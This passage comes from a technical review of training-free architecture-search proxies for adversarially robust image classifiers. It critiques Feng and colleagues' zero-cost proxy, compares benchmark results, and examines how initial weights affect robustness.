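| Random search on clean accuracy | 77.9 | 47.0 |
| KNAS | 76.7 | 47.2 |
| EigenNAS | 76.6 | 47.1 |
| nwot | 76.6 | 47.1 |
| NASI | 66.6 | 37.9 |
| AdvRush | 58.7 | 33.0 |
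| DARTS | 33.2 | 21.3 |

Three of the four training-free methods found architectures about as robust as the best of 150 random ones. This saves computing time, because adversarially training 150 networks takes roughly 280 GPU hours at the benchmark's average training time. The best of 150 random architectures would typically rank around 43rd of the 6,466.

Attacking the images before taking the measurement made almost no difference. KNAS, which uses attacked images, is 0.1 points ahead of nwot, which uses only clean ones. EigenNAS and nwot match on all five accuracies that Wu and colleagues list, so they probably selected the same architecture.

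There is also very little room for improvement. Random search on clean accuracy comes within 1.2 points of the most robust architecture, and a perfect robustness proxy would improve on nwot by 1.1 points. Local search loses only 0.3 points of PGD accuracy when guided by clean accuracy instead of PGD accuracy. With 10,000 test images, one network's measured accuracy near 48% has a standard error of half a point, although comparing two networks on the same images is more precise.

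Cutting one or two of the cell's six edges only slightly lowers the best accuracy an architecture can reach. The best architecture with no edges cut has 48.3% PGD accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the best with one edge cut and 47.1% for the best with two. The best result drops sharply, to 31.9%, only when four edges are cut.

Valentim and colleagues argue that adversarial training during a search hides what the architecture contributes, and the narrow range among the best networks here is consistent with that. Their best network reached 93% clean accuracy and 47% under FGSM after standard training, and about 40% under AutoAttack after adversarial training. But the gains may also be small because the networks in NAS-Bench-201 all share one skeleton. Huang and colleagues adversarially trained WideResNets of similar size and found that robust accuracy varied by about 6 points.

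## A proxy derived from a bound on the adversarial loss

The kernel scores that did best in the tests by Wu and colleagues need attacked images. In *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025) wanted a proxy that needs only clean images and random weights. They started from an upper bound on a trained network's error on attacked images and replaced its parts one by one with quantities easier to compute. They then tested the resulting proxy on Tiny-RobustBench, their own collection of 223 adversarially trained networks from the DARTS search space.

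### From a training bound to a score

In the table below, $E_t$ is the squared error on the clean training images after training for time $t$, and $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel before training. $\hat{E}_t$ and $\hat{\lambda}$ are the same quantities for attacked images. $C$ measures how sharply the loss curves as the pixels change, and $k$ is the average entry of the kernel matrix.

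| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the training error | $E_t \le e^{-\lambda t} E_0$ | Proved for infinitely wide networks |
| Use attacked images instead of clean ones | $\hat{E}_t \le e^{-\hat{\lambda} t} \hat{E}_0$ | Assumed |
| Replace the initial error with curvature | $e^{-\hat{\lambda} t}\, C$ | Correlation observed in trained networks |
| Replace $-\hat{\lambda}$ with $\lambda$ | $e^{\lambda t}\, C$ | Correlation observed between architectures |
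| Replace $\lambda$ with the average kernel entry | $e^{kt}\, C$ | Borrowed from an earlier proxy |

The proxy is $R = -e^{kt}C$, with the minus sign so that higher scores predict greater robustness. The ranking of architectures depends only on $kt + \log C$, so raising $kt$ by 1 has the same effect as multiplying the curvature $C$ by about 2.7.

The bound on the training error uses the smallest eigenvalue because it governs the part of the error that shrinks most slowly. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.01, the error at $t = 300$ is at most 5% of its initial value. *NASI* (2021) notes that the kernel is constant only in the limit of infinite width. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) found that several predictions of the infinite-width theory did not carry over to practical architectures of realistic width.

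The theorem covers the images the network trains on. It would apply to attacked images if the attacker altered each image once, before training, and the network then trained on that fixed set. Adversarial training generates new attacks at every step, and standard training uses unaltered images, so neither meets this condition. Robust accuracy is also measured on test images, which the theorem does not cover.

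For the curvature, Feng and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at two points, the image itself and a point at distance $h$ in the direction of an FGSM step:

$$C = \left\lVert \frac{\nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h} \right\rVert, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))}{\lVert \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x)) \rVert}$$

For small $h$ this approximates the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the pixels, if the step points in the direction of greatest curvature. The link between that eigenvalue and the adversarial loss comes from *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which followed a path of weights from one trained model to another and found that the eigenvalue and the adversarial loss rose and fell together. All the models on such a path share one architecture, and the two at its ends are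 fully trained, but the proxy works only if the same relation holds between different architectures with random weights.

The theory behind the link also requires the loss gradient to point along the direction of greatest curvature. Feng and colleagues cite measurements on CIFAR-10 in which this alignment rose from 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning to 0.90 afterwards, where 1 is perfect alignment. They take this as support for the approximation, but both figures come from trained networks.

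Feng and colleagues set $h$ to 50, which changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by $50/\sqrt{3072} = 0.90$. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that is 230/255. If the inputs are first divided by a typical standard deviation of 0.25, it is still about 57/255. The two gradients therefore come from points much farther apart than an attack of size 8/255 could reach. The second point is an oversized FGSM image, although Feng and colleagues describe their proxy as needing no adversarial examples.

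The proxy's Kendall's tau on the 223 networks stayed at 0.33 as $h$ varied from 0.5 to 5,000. Feng and colleagues conclude that the proxy is not sensitive to $h$. But a measure of local curvature should change when the step $h$ grows ten-thousandfold, so $C$ may contribute little to the ranking, or may reflect something other than curvature, such as the overall size of the gradients.

The time $t$ also no longer has its original meaning. Feng and colleagues set it to five million, although their networks train for 105 epochs, and explain that in practice $t$ balances the two factors.

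### An average in place of the smallest eigenvalue

*KNAS* (2021) introduced the average kernel entry as a proxy for clean accuracy, under the name MGM. Among 200 NAS-Bench-201 networks on CIFAR-100, high values went with high validation accuracy. Feng and colleagues compute it from 25 data samples and 50 randomly chosen weights in each of 11 layers. If $g_i^m$ is the gradient of the network's output for sample $i$ with respect to the chosen weights in layer $m$, then

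$$k = \frac{1}{M N^2} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{i,j=1}^{N} \left\langle g_i^m, g_j^m \right\rangle = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left\lVert \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i^m \right\rVert^2$$

So $k$ is the squared length of the average gradient, averaged over the layers. It's large when the gradients are long or when different images have similar gradients.

The smallest eigenvalue can fall when the average entry rises. Suppose two images each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and $c$ with each other. When $c$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the average entry rises from 0.75 to 0.95, but the smallest eigenvalue falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Unless the gradients also change in length, the estimate moves in the opposite direction from the quantity it should estimate.

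### The change of sign

The original bound on the adversarial loss improves as $\hat{\lambda}$ grows, but the proxy's score gets worse as $\lambda$, the clean counterpart of $\hat{\lambda}$, grows. Feng and colleagues justify this reversal by observing that $\lambda$ correlates positively with clean accuracy and negatively with robust accuracy, which they attribute to the known trade-off between the two. That trade-off is mainly about how a network is trained, since training an architecture to resist attacks usually lowers its clean accuracy. It doesn't follow that, among architectures trained the same way, those with high clean accuracy have low robust accuracy.

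They also offer a proof, which doesn't work. They rearrange the limit on the training error into an inequality for each eigenvalue and add the two inequalities together. The rearrangement should give

$$\lambda \le \frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{E_0}{E_t}$$

but they have the inequality the other way round. Correcting this would not rescue the argument. They turn the sum into an equation by adding a margin $\xi$, which gives $\hat{\lambda} = -\lambda + S + \xi$, where $S$ depends on the errors before and after training. From the minus sign they conclude that the eigenvalues are negatively correlated. But $S + \xi$ is different for each architecture, and any two numbers satisfy an equation of this form. Three architectures with eigenvalue pairs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) satisfy it with $S + \xi$ equal to 2, 4 and 6, and their eigenvalues are perfectly positively correlated.

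The reversal is even less plausible for small attacks. As the attack size goes to zero, the attacked images approach the clean ones and $\hat{\lambda}$ approaches $\lambda$, at least in the wide networks that the theory covers. The two eigenvalues must therefore rank architectures in nearly the same order when the attack is small.

The adversarially trained networks of NAS-RobBench-201 provide a numerical test. Clean and PGD accuracy have a Spearman correlation of 0.985 there, which leaves almost no room for a score to correlate positively with one and negatively with the other. That is possible only if the score's correlation with clean accuracy is below

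$$\sqrt{1 - 0.985^2} = 0.17$$

A score with a rho of 0.5 with clean accuracy would have a rho of at least 0.34 with PGD accuracy. The limit is looser in the DARTS search space. Among the seven adversarially trained networks that Ha and colleagues compared, the two accuracies had a rho of 0.86, so a score with a positive rho below 0.51 with clean accuracy could have a negative rho with PGD accuracy. Tiny-RobustBench records both accuracies for all 223 networks, but Feng and colleagues do not report the correlation between them, which would determine how far a score's correlations with the two could differ.

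A difference between search spaces could explain the observation without any conflict between accuracy and robustness. *KNAS* found the positive correlation with clean accuracy on NAS-Bench-201, while the negative correlation with robust accuracy comes from the DARTS space. A proxy's correlation with the same target often changes sign between search spaces. For example, *FENAS* (2026) reports a tau of −0.19 between the fisher score and clean accuracy on NAS-Bench-101, and 0.35 on NAS-Bench-201.

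Two errors may also cancel each other. For gradients of a given length, a low average entry goes with a high smallest eigenvalue. The proxy favors architectures with a low average, so it may select those with the high smallest eigenvalue that the original bound called for. The proxy would then work partly for the reason the theory started with, and the change of sign would only correct a poor estimate. Researchers could check this by computing the actual smallest eigenvalues for the 223 networks.

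### Rankings after standard and adversarial training

Feng and colleagues first tested the proxy on the attack data of Jung and colleagues, which come from NAS-Bench-201 networks with standard training. At an attack size of 0.1/255, tau is 0.38 for all four attacks. It rises to 0.47 for larger FGSM attacks. For the other three attacks, tau at larger sizes ranges from 0.35 to −0.07, and it is close to zero under strong APGD and Square attacks. Feng and colleagues attribute the decline to the networks' near-zero accuracy under strong attacks.

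At 0.1/255, robust accuracy is nearly the same as clean accuracy, so the proxy's tau with clean accuracy must also be about 0.38. *FENAS* reports a higher tau, 0.578, for the parameter count. Under FGSM at 8/255, the rho that Ha and colleagues measured for the parameter count corresponds to a tau of about 0.56 if scores and accuracies are roughly normally distributed. So on NAS-Bench-201, the parameter count predicts FGSM accuracy better than this proxy does.

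The 223 networks are a more relevant test because they were all trained against seven-step PGD at 8/255. The proxy has a tau of 0.33 with their adversarial accuracy, compared with 0.23 for synflow, 0.15 for both grad-norm and snip, and 0.10 for grasp. Tau is −0.01 for Fisher, −0.14 for jacov and −0.29 for MGM. With 223 networks, the standard error of each value is 0.04 to 0.05.

MGM, whose tau is negative, is one of the proxy's two components. Reversing its sign gives a tau of 0.29, so combining it with the curvature adds only 0.04, for a tau of 0.33. Feng and colleagues also varied $t$, which sets the balance between the two components. Tau stayed between 0.29 and 0.34 as $t$ went from 50,000 to 50 million, and fell to 0.26 at 500 million. They appear to have used the same 223 networks to justify the sign, study $t$ and compare the proxy with others, so 0.33 may be somewhat higher than the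 proxy would score on new networks.

Jacov's negative value means that choosing DARTS networks for their high jacov scores would work slightly worse than choosing at random. Jacov was nevertheless prominent in the random forests of Lukasik and colleagues. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because a random forest can use a negative relationship as well as a positive one. The networks also differ in search space and training. The search space alone could explain the difference, since jacov's usefulness for predicting clean accuracy also varies between spaces.

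The comparison doesn't include parameter count, which would be especially informative here. When Feng and colleagues used the proxy to score 1,000 random DARTS architectures, most of the top 100 had many operations with learnable weights and few pooling operations or skip connections. Counting convolutions might therefore produce much of the same ranking.

### What a tau of 0.33 buys

A tau of 0.33 means that the proxy puts about two-thirds of pairs in the right order. A designer who scores many architectures and trains only the best one can gain more than this suggests. If scores and robust accuracies follow a joint normal distribution, tau corresponds to an ordinary correlation of

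$$r = \sin\left(\frac{\pi \tau}{2}\right) = \sin(0.518) = 0.50$$

The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The architecture with that score should then have a robust accuracy 0.50 × 3.24 = 1.6 standard deviations above average. To do equally well without a proxy, a designer would have to adversarially train about 12 random architectures and keep the most robust. The table gives the same calculation for other scores from the comparison.

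| Score | Tau | Pairs in the right order | Top of 1,000: standard deviations above average | Equivalent to the best of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 0.33 | 67% | 1.6 | 12 networks |
| MGM with its sign reversed | 0.29 | 65% | 1.4 | 8 networks |
| synflow | 0.23 | 62% | 1.1 | 5 networks |
| grad-norm or snip | 0.15 | 58% | 0.8 | 2 to 3 networks |
| jacov | −0.14 | 43% | −0.7 | Worse than a random choice |

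Avoiding a dozen adversarial training runs is useful, but the gain in accuracy depends on how much robust accuracy varies between architectures. If its standard deviation were 1 point, choosing an architecture with the proxy would gain 1.6 points on average. A single choice could gain much more or less, and about one in thirty would be worse than the average architecture.

Sampling error in tau makes the estimate rough. The 95% range for tau, 0.25 to 0.41, puts the estimate anywhere from the best of 6 networks to the best of 24. The calculation also assumes that the proxy works as well at the very top of the ranking as elsewhere.

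Skip connections give a specific reason to doubt that assumption. Most of the top 100 architectures have no skip connections, whereas only about 29% of random cells would have none, given seven possible operations on each of eight edges. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this is a misjudgement, because networks without skip connections can be hard to train and are then usually less robust. They say the proxy ignores the effect of skip connections, but it may penalise them, since skip connections tend to make gradients at initialisation larger and the score falls as $k$ rises.

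The architecture that the proxy ranked first among the 223 did perform well, with 42.93% accuracy under seven-step PGD. Feng and colleagues also deliberately damaged the search space by adding noise to 3×3 separable convolutions. Three searches using the proxy selected this operation far less often than before the noise was added.

### The networks that the search found

For the search, Feng and colleagues scored 1,000 random DARTS architectures and adversarially trained the one with the highest score. Scoring took 0.017 GPU days, or about 25 minutes. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 85.60% clean accuracy, 52.75% under 20-step PGD and 49.97% under AutoAttack.

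The paper lacks the simplest control, which would be to train a few of the 1,000 architectures chosen at random. Without it, we can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from the proxy and how much from the search space and the training recipe. The closest comparison is with random architectures ranked using the shared weights of one large, adversarially trained network. The best of these had 84.34% clean accuracy and 50.79% accuracy under PGD, and finding it took about 500 times as much compute as the proxy search.

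In that comparison, the network chosen by the proxy has 83.67% clean accuracy and 52.00% under PGD, which is lower than the headline result. Feng and colleagues report elsewhere that two runs of the search averaged 82.90% clean accuracy and 51.98% under PGD, and say that researchers in this field conventionally report the best architecture. The two-run average under PGD is about half a standard deviation higher than that of architectures chosen by nwot, which averaged 51.53% with a standard deviation of 0.89 points.

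The search with reversed MGM found a network with 49.07% accuracy under PGD, 2.9 points below the 52.00% from the search with the full proxy. Feng and colleagues see this gap as evidence for the full proxy. But by the calculation above, the two scores should differ by only 0.2 standard deviations on average, and each search produced a single network. Most of the gap must come from chance or from how the scores behave at the extremes.

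The next table shows percent accuracy under AutoAttack on three datasets. P-DARTS searches for clean accuracy, and RACL and DSRNA search for robustness. All three methods involve training during the search.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 49.97 | 29.95 | 10.38 |
| RACL | 48.59 | 22.92 | 8.99 |
| P-DARTS | 48.52 | 24.07 | 8.77 |
| CRoZe | 48.14 | 22.82 | 8.36 |
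| grad-norm | 46.69 | 25.58 | 9.25 |
| DSRNA | 44.87 | 25.20 | 6.47 |
| ResNet-18 | 43.22 | 18.02 | 7.91 |
| synflow | 42.45 | 22.46 | 9.42 |

The strongest evidence for the proxy is that its network comes first on all three datasets, with a large lead on CIFAR-100. But the order of the other methods varies considerably between datasets. Synflow comes last on CIFAR-10 and second on ImageNet, which suggests that one network per method is too few to rank the methods reliably. The ImageNet networks also had only 30 epochs of a fast form of adversarial training.

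For CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues took the figures for CRoZe, grad-norm and synflow from Ha and colleagues. They left out DrNAS and AdvRush, which both scored above 49.97% in that comparison. Differences in training could explain the gap, but AdvRush also did better in Feng and colleagues' own test with transferred attacks. Its network correctly classified 66.12% of images attacked using the proxy's network, while the proxy's network correctly classified 64.24% of images attacked using AdvRush's.

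The architecture chosen on CIFAR-10 had mixed results when trained on other data. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it had the highest PGD accuracy of the networks compared, 91.64%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it had the highest clean and FGSM accuracy, but only 15.72% under PGD, compared with 22.74% for P-DARTS and 24.32% for DSRNA. An architecture chosen for robustness on one dataset can thus lose most of its advantage on another, even when it still has the highest FGSM accuracy.

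Feng and colleagues also searched a space of wide residual networks. The network they chose reached 53.89% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.43% for NADAR, a conventional search for robust networks that took 26 times as long in the same space. The 0.46-point lead comes from one network and could be due to chance, but even matching NADAR in so much less time would be useful.

### Tests by a rival group

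Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested Feng's proxy in *TRNAS*, which proposes another proxy called R-Score. R-Score combines a measure of how linearly a network's activations behave with a measure of how consistent its features are. Their test is the closest thing to an outside check on Feng's proxy, though they have an interest in the outcome because R-Score competes with it.

The supplement to *TRNAS* reports searches on NAS-RobBench-201 in which each method could score up to 1,000 architectures. Feng's proxy found one with 77.9% clean accuracy and 47.0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, where the best possible was 48.1%. The PGD accuracy equals what Wu and colleagues got from a random search guided by clean accuracy, and is 0.2 points below their result for KNAS. KNAS selects for a high average kernel entry, while Feng's proxy selects for a low one, so such close results suggest that the sign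 of the kernel term matters little in this search space.

R-Score led to the best architecture in the benchmark. Its advantage is less clear in the DARTS space, where its networks averaged 52.96% accuracy under PGD over 20 searches, with a standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with 52.75% for Feng's best network.

Yang and colleagues also reused the 223 networks and found that Feng's proxy gave some of them identical scores despite clear differences in robustness. In their plot of such cases, the scores are all about $-10^{100}$, which looks like a placeholder for numbers too large to store. In single precision, an exponential overflows once its exponent exceeds about 88, which can easily happen when $t$ is five million. Ranking by $kt + \log C$ would give the same order without the overflow.

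Their timings also contradict the claim that the proxy is faster than CRoZe. On the same computer, Feng's proxy took 4.66 seconds per architecture and CRoZe took 2.04. Part of the original speed advantage came from scoring 1,000 candidates with the proxy but 5,000 with CRoZe.

Yang and colleagues used the same 223 networks, so their work does not test whether the tau of 0.33 holds on new ones. No such test seems to have appeared by October 2026.

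### Vision transformers

The networks discussed so far are all convolutional. The closest large test on transformers is *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025), which examined 3,000 vision transformers on eight datasets whose images differ from the training images, for example through blur, noise or a change from photographs to sketches. No attacker chooses these changes to cause errors, so the results may not carry over to adversarial attacks.

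Ho and colleagues avoided training 3,000 networks from scratch by taking 1,000 architectures from each of three existing large networks and keeping the shared weights. They compared nine training-free scores, including one designed for adversarial robustness. The scores predicted accuracy on ordinary images well but were largely ineffective on the altered datasets, where the parameter and operation counts did better.

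Clean accuracy did not predict accuracy on the altered images very well either, unlike in NAS-RobBench-201. Among the architectural features that Ho and colleagues examined, the embedding dimension (the length of the vector that represents each image patch) generally had the highest correlation with accuracy on the altered datasets. A designer can read it directly from the architecture's description. We don't yet know whether it also predicts resistance to adversarial attacks, since no comparable collection of adversarially trained transformers seems to exist.

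## One architecture with different initial weights

A proxy's value depends on the random initial weights as well as on the architecture. Two networks with the same architecture can start with weights that differ in scale, which is their typical size, or in the draw, which is the particular set of random numbers sampled at that scale. The designer chooses the initialisation rule that sets the scale, so they already know the scale. Measuring the initial weights of a single architecture is therefore worthwhile only if the draw also affects robustness.

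### A bound that grows with the initial weights

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, argue that both large initial weights and long training make a network more vulnerable. Ennadir and colleagues had presented an earlier version at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. Their main subject is graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them, such as papers that cite one another. They also prove a bound for ordinary networks with $T$ layers:

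$$\gamma = \epsilon \prod_{i=1}^{T} \left( 2^t \,\big\|W_0^{(i)}\big\| + 2^{t+1}\, \big\|W_*^{(i)}\big\| \right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the maximum Euclidean length of the attacker's change to the input, $t$ is the number of training epochs, $W_0^{(i)}$ is the initial weight matrix of layer $i$, and $W_*^{(i)}$ is the matrix that training converges to. The norm is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The result, $\gamma$, is an upper bound on the adversarial risk, which is the largest change in output that an attacker can cause, averaged over inputs.

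The proof first bounds the effect of an attack on a network with given weights. Each layer stretches a change in its input by a factor of at most the layer's spectral norm, and activation functions such as ReLU don't stretch it further. The $T$ layers together therefore stretch it by at most the product of their norms.

The rest of the proof limits how much the norms can grow during training. It assumes that the gradient of the loss changes at most $L$ times as fast as the weights. Since the gradient is zero at $W_*$, its length at $W_t$ is at most $L\|W_t - W_*\|$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then gives

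$$\|W_{t+1}\| \le (1 + \eta L)\,\|W_t\| + \eta L\,\|W_*\|$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is at most $1/L$, so each step can at most double the contribution of the initial norm, which gives the factor $2^t$. Ennadir and colleagues trained their graph networks for 300 epochs, and $2^{300}$ is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so the bound allows practically any change in output. They point out that $(1 + \eta L)^t$ can replace $2^t$ and is roughly linear in $t$ when the learning rate is small. The linear approximation holds only while $t\eta L$ is well below 1. With $\eta L = 0.01$ and 300 epochs, the factor is about 20, but the approximation gives 4.

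An upper bound can rise while the quantity it bounds falls. This happens in a network with a single weight $w$ and output $wx$, trained on the loss $(w - 1)^2/2$ with a learning rate of 0.1. If $w$ starts at 3, it falls to about 1.7 after ten steps, which makes the output less sensitive to $x$. Meanwhile, the bound for $\epsilon = 1$ rises from 5 to 5,120. After 300 steps, networks that started at 0 and 3 both have a weight of 1 and are equally sensitive, but the bound is 2.5 times as high for the one that started at 3.

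Ennadir and colleagues also prove a bound for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have a single minimum. This bound multiplies the initial norm by $(1 - \mu/L)^t$, where $\mu$ is the loss's smallest curvature, so the influence of the initial weights fades with training. A strongly convex loss satisfies the assumptions of both bounds, so the same network can have one valid bound that rises with the number of epochs and another that falls.

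The losses of real networks have many minima, and the initial weights can determine which one training reaches. This is probably the main way the initial weights could affect the final network's robustness. The bound contains the final weights $W_*$ but doesn't relate them to the initial weights.

### Experiments on graphs and digits

The experiments are better evidence than the bound. Ennadir and colleagues trained two-layer graph networks on two collections of linked papers, Cora and CiteSeer, and repeated each experiment ten times. The attacks added or removed a number of links equal to at most 40% of the original total. One attack was a version of PGD for graphs. Another, Mettack, accounts for how the network would train on the altered graph.

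When the initial weights came from a normal distribution, a larger standard deviation led to a larger drop from clean to attacked accuracy, under both attacks and on both datasets. With attacks on 30% or 40% of the links, the choice of standard deviation made a difference of 5 to 15 points. Scaling up uniform weights or orthogonal matrices had a similar effect.

In tests with two further attacks, the standard deviation of the initial weights ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. He initialisation would use about 0.037 for the first layer of the Cora network, which has 1,433 inputs, so even the smallest value tested was nearly three times the usual one. The tests therefore show that oversized weights in this layer do harm, but not that weights below the usual scale would help.

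As training continued, accuracy under attack rose to a peak and then declined, a less simple pattern than the bound suggests, while clean accuracy levelled off. Ennadir and colleagues recommend stopping near the peak. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had also found that training image classifiers for too long damaged their robustness.

The largest difference came from a network trained on MNIST digits. Ennadir and colleagues compared uniform, orthogonal, He and Xavier initialisation (Xavier sets the variance from the number of outputs as well as inputs). All four gave similar clean accuracy, but accuracy under PGD with an attack size of 0.1 differed by around 60 points between the best and worst, according to the main text. The largest gap in the abstract is 50 points.

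The cause of this gap is unclear because the paper doesn't give the scale of the uniform weights in this test. One badly scaled option among the four would be enough to produce it. The PGD steps were also 0.1 in size, as large as the attack limit, so an attack with smaller steps could give a different gap.

### How initial weights can survive training

A linear model shows how large initial weights could reduce robustness without reducing clean accuracy much. Its gradient is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training can't change any part of the weight vector that is perpendicular to all of them. With 1,000 input features and 100 training examples, the weight vector keeps its random initial values along at least 900 perpendicular directions. On average, that preserves at least 90% of its initial squared length.

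If the test inputs resemble the training inputs, these leftover weights barely affect clean accuracy. An attacker can still use them, because an attack may change the input in any direction. Doubling the initial scale doubles this part of the model's sensitivity. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would gradually remove it.

This explanation may apply less to the image classifiers that proxies usually rank. In NAS-Bench-201 networks, normalisation cancels the scale of the convolutions' weights, so the initial scale mainly affects how quickly training changes the weights' direction.

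### Width and depth under different initialisations

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied how the effects of width and depth depend on the initialisation. They measure what they call perturbation stability:

$$\mathscr{P}(f, \epsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{x, \hat{x}, W} \left\| \nabla_x f(x; W)^\top (x - \hat{x}) \right\|_2$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is a random point within distance $\epsilon$ of the input $x$. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable network. To first order, it measures the average effect of random noise, without using an attacker or a label. For a $d$-dimensional input it is roughly $\epsilon \|J\|_F / \sqrt{d}$, so it is essentially a rescaled Jacobian norm.

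For a fully connected ReLU network with $L$ layers of width $m$ and $o$ outputs, they prove that under He initialisation, up to constants,

$$\frac{\mathscr{P}(f, \epsilon)}{\epsilon} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{L^3 m}{d}}\; e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}$$

The last term is what the Jacobian norm of an untrained network would give, since that norm is about $\sqrt{o}$ at any width or depth. The other term grows with width up to $m = L^3/2$ and then shrinks. For a ten-layer network and 784-pixel MNIST images, the bound is about 4.6 at a width of 16, 15 at 500 and 0.12 at 10,000.

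Under He initialisation, this bound rises with depth. LeCun initialisation halves the variance of each weight, which multiplies the bound by $(\sqrt{2}/2)^{L-2}$ and makes it fall with depth. Zhu and colleagues tested both predictions on MNIST with networks of 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384. Perturbation stability first rose and then fell with width. It increased with depth under He initialisation and decreased under LeCun initialisation.

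Less sensitivity to noise doesn't necessarily mean more robustness. LeCun weights are smaller than He weights by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ in every layer, so with the same random numbers and no bias terms, the outputs and Jacobian of a ten-layer network are $2^5 = 32$ times smaller. This rescaling doesn't change any label, so the two untrained networks are equally easy to fool. Any difference in robustness has to arise during training, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks are hard to train from LeCun weights because the signal shrinks at each layer.

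Zhu and colleagues' comparison with earlier theory gives another reason to be cautious about reading trends from upper bounds. They converted a bound by Huang and colleagues to their own measure, using an initialisation common in theoretical work. The converted bound grows with the square root of the width and is about 580,000 for ten layers of width 10,000. Their own bound hardly changes with width and is about 1 for the same case.

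### When training moves the weights far

The initial scale also affects how far the weights move relative to where they started. Zhu and colleagues measure this by the ratio

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_l \|W_l(t) - W_l(0)\|_F}{\sum_l \|W_l(0)\|_F}$$

A small $\kappa$ indicates lazy training. With He initialisation, $\kappa$ was small in their two-layer networks and decreased with width. To make the weights move far from their initial values, they drew the initial weights with a standard deviation of $1/m^2$, where $m$ is the width. At a width of 1,000, that is one millionth, compared with about 0.045 under He initialisation. After training, these networks were much less sensitive to noise than the lazily trained ones, and their sensitivity decreased steadily with width.

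The tiny initial weights lowered clean accuracy only slightly. A 110-layer residual network reached 92.14% on CIFAR-10 with them and 92.89% with He initialisation. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 70.55% and 71.08%. The paper doesn't report these networks' accuracy under attack, so it doesn't show whether they were also more robust.

These results are a problem for proxies measured on the untrained network. If $\kappa$ is 10, the norm of the initial weights is at most about a ninth of the norm of the final weights, so measuring the initial weights gives little direct information about the final network. Lazy training preserves much more of the initial network, but Wang and colleagues proved that lazily trained networks can be vulnerable to an attack that takes a single gradient step.

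Initial weights can matter a great deal if they come from earlier training. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that adversarial training from random weights fails when the attacks are too large. Changing the random initialisation made no major difference, but starting from a network already trained against smaller attacks made a large one, even with only five more epochs.

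On CIFAR-10, they took a network trained at 8/255 and continued training it at 16/255. It reached 32% accuracy under PGD at 16/255, compared with 18% for an ordinary network trained only at 8/255, but its clean accuracy was lower (75% against 87%). Starting from weights produced by standard training did not help. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, 2024) also starts adversarial fine-tuning from robustly pretrained weights. A score computed from such weights would reflect earlier training, so it wouldn't be a zero-cost proxy.

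### Different draws at the same scale

The bound of Ennadir and colleagues barely changes between random draws of the initial weights at a given scale. In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the spectral norm of normally distributed weights varies by only about 1% between draws, whereas doubling the scale doubles it. The experiments on scale are little help in comparing draws either, because they compare averages over ten runs, which removes most of the effect of the draw.

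A direct test would draw many sets of initial weights for one architecture, compute the proxy for each, and then train them all. Neither Ennadir and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report such a test. Adversarially training 20 copies would take only about 37 GPU hours, based on the NAS-RobBench-201 average of about 1.8 per network. Even a weak correlation would be useful. If robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 points between draws and a correlation of 0.3 with the proxy, choosing the best-scoring of 1,000 draws would gain about half a point on average, with a few seconds of computation per draw.

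The random seed of a training run usually sets the initial weights, the order of the images, their random crops and often the starting points of the attacks. Differences between seeds therefore combine all these effects, and only some of the variation could be predicted from the initial weights.

Wu and colleagues trained every architecture with three seeds, but their accuracy tables don't show how much the results vary between seeds. The architectures' clean accuracy after standard training has a rank correlation (rho) of 0.970 with their PGD accuracy after adversarial training. The two accuracies come from separate training runs, so they don't share chance errors. As a rough limit, chance therefore accounts for at most about 6% of the variance in the PGD ranking ($1 - 0.970^2$).

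That is a small share of the variation across the whole search space, where Wu and colleagues report FGSM accuracies on CIFAR-10 from about 40% to 70%. It could still matter among the best architectures. If PGD accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 points across architectures, 6% of the variance would correspond to a chance error of about 1.2 points, slightly more than the 1.1-point gap between the best architecture and the one that nwot selects.

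Proxies also vary with the random draw of initial weights. In a fully connected ReLU network under He initialisation, each hidden layer of width $m$ multiplies the squared length of the gradient by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/m$. With ten hidden layers of 100 units each, the gradient's length varies by roughly 35% between draws. With 1,000 units per layer, it varies by about 11%. Two architectures can differ by as little as this, so a single draw may rank them incorrectly.

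Using more images removes only part of this variation, because every image passes through the same random weights. When Mellor and colleagues redrew the weights, Nwot's scores still separated good architectures from bad ones, but ranking the good ones against each other is much harder.

Computing some proxies adds random variation. For their average kernel entry, Feng and colleagues sample only 50 weights in each of 11 layers. If the gradients are roughly normally distributed and the layers contribute equally, this sampling makes the result vary by about 6% for the same network and images.

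### Ranking architectures that are nearly equal

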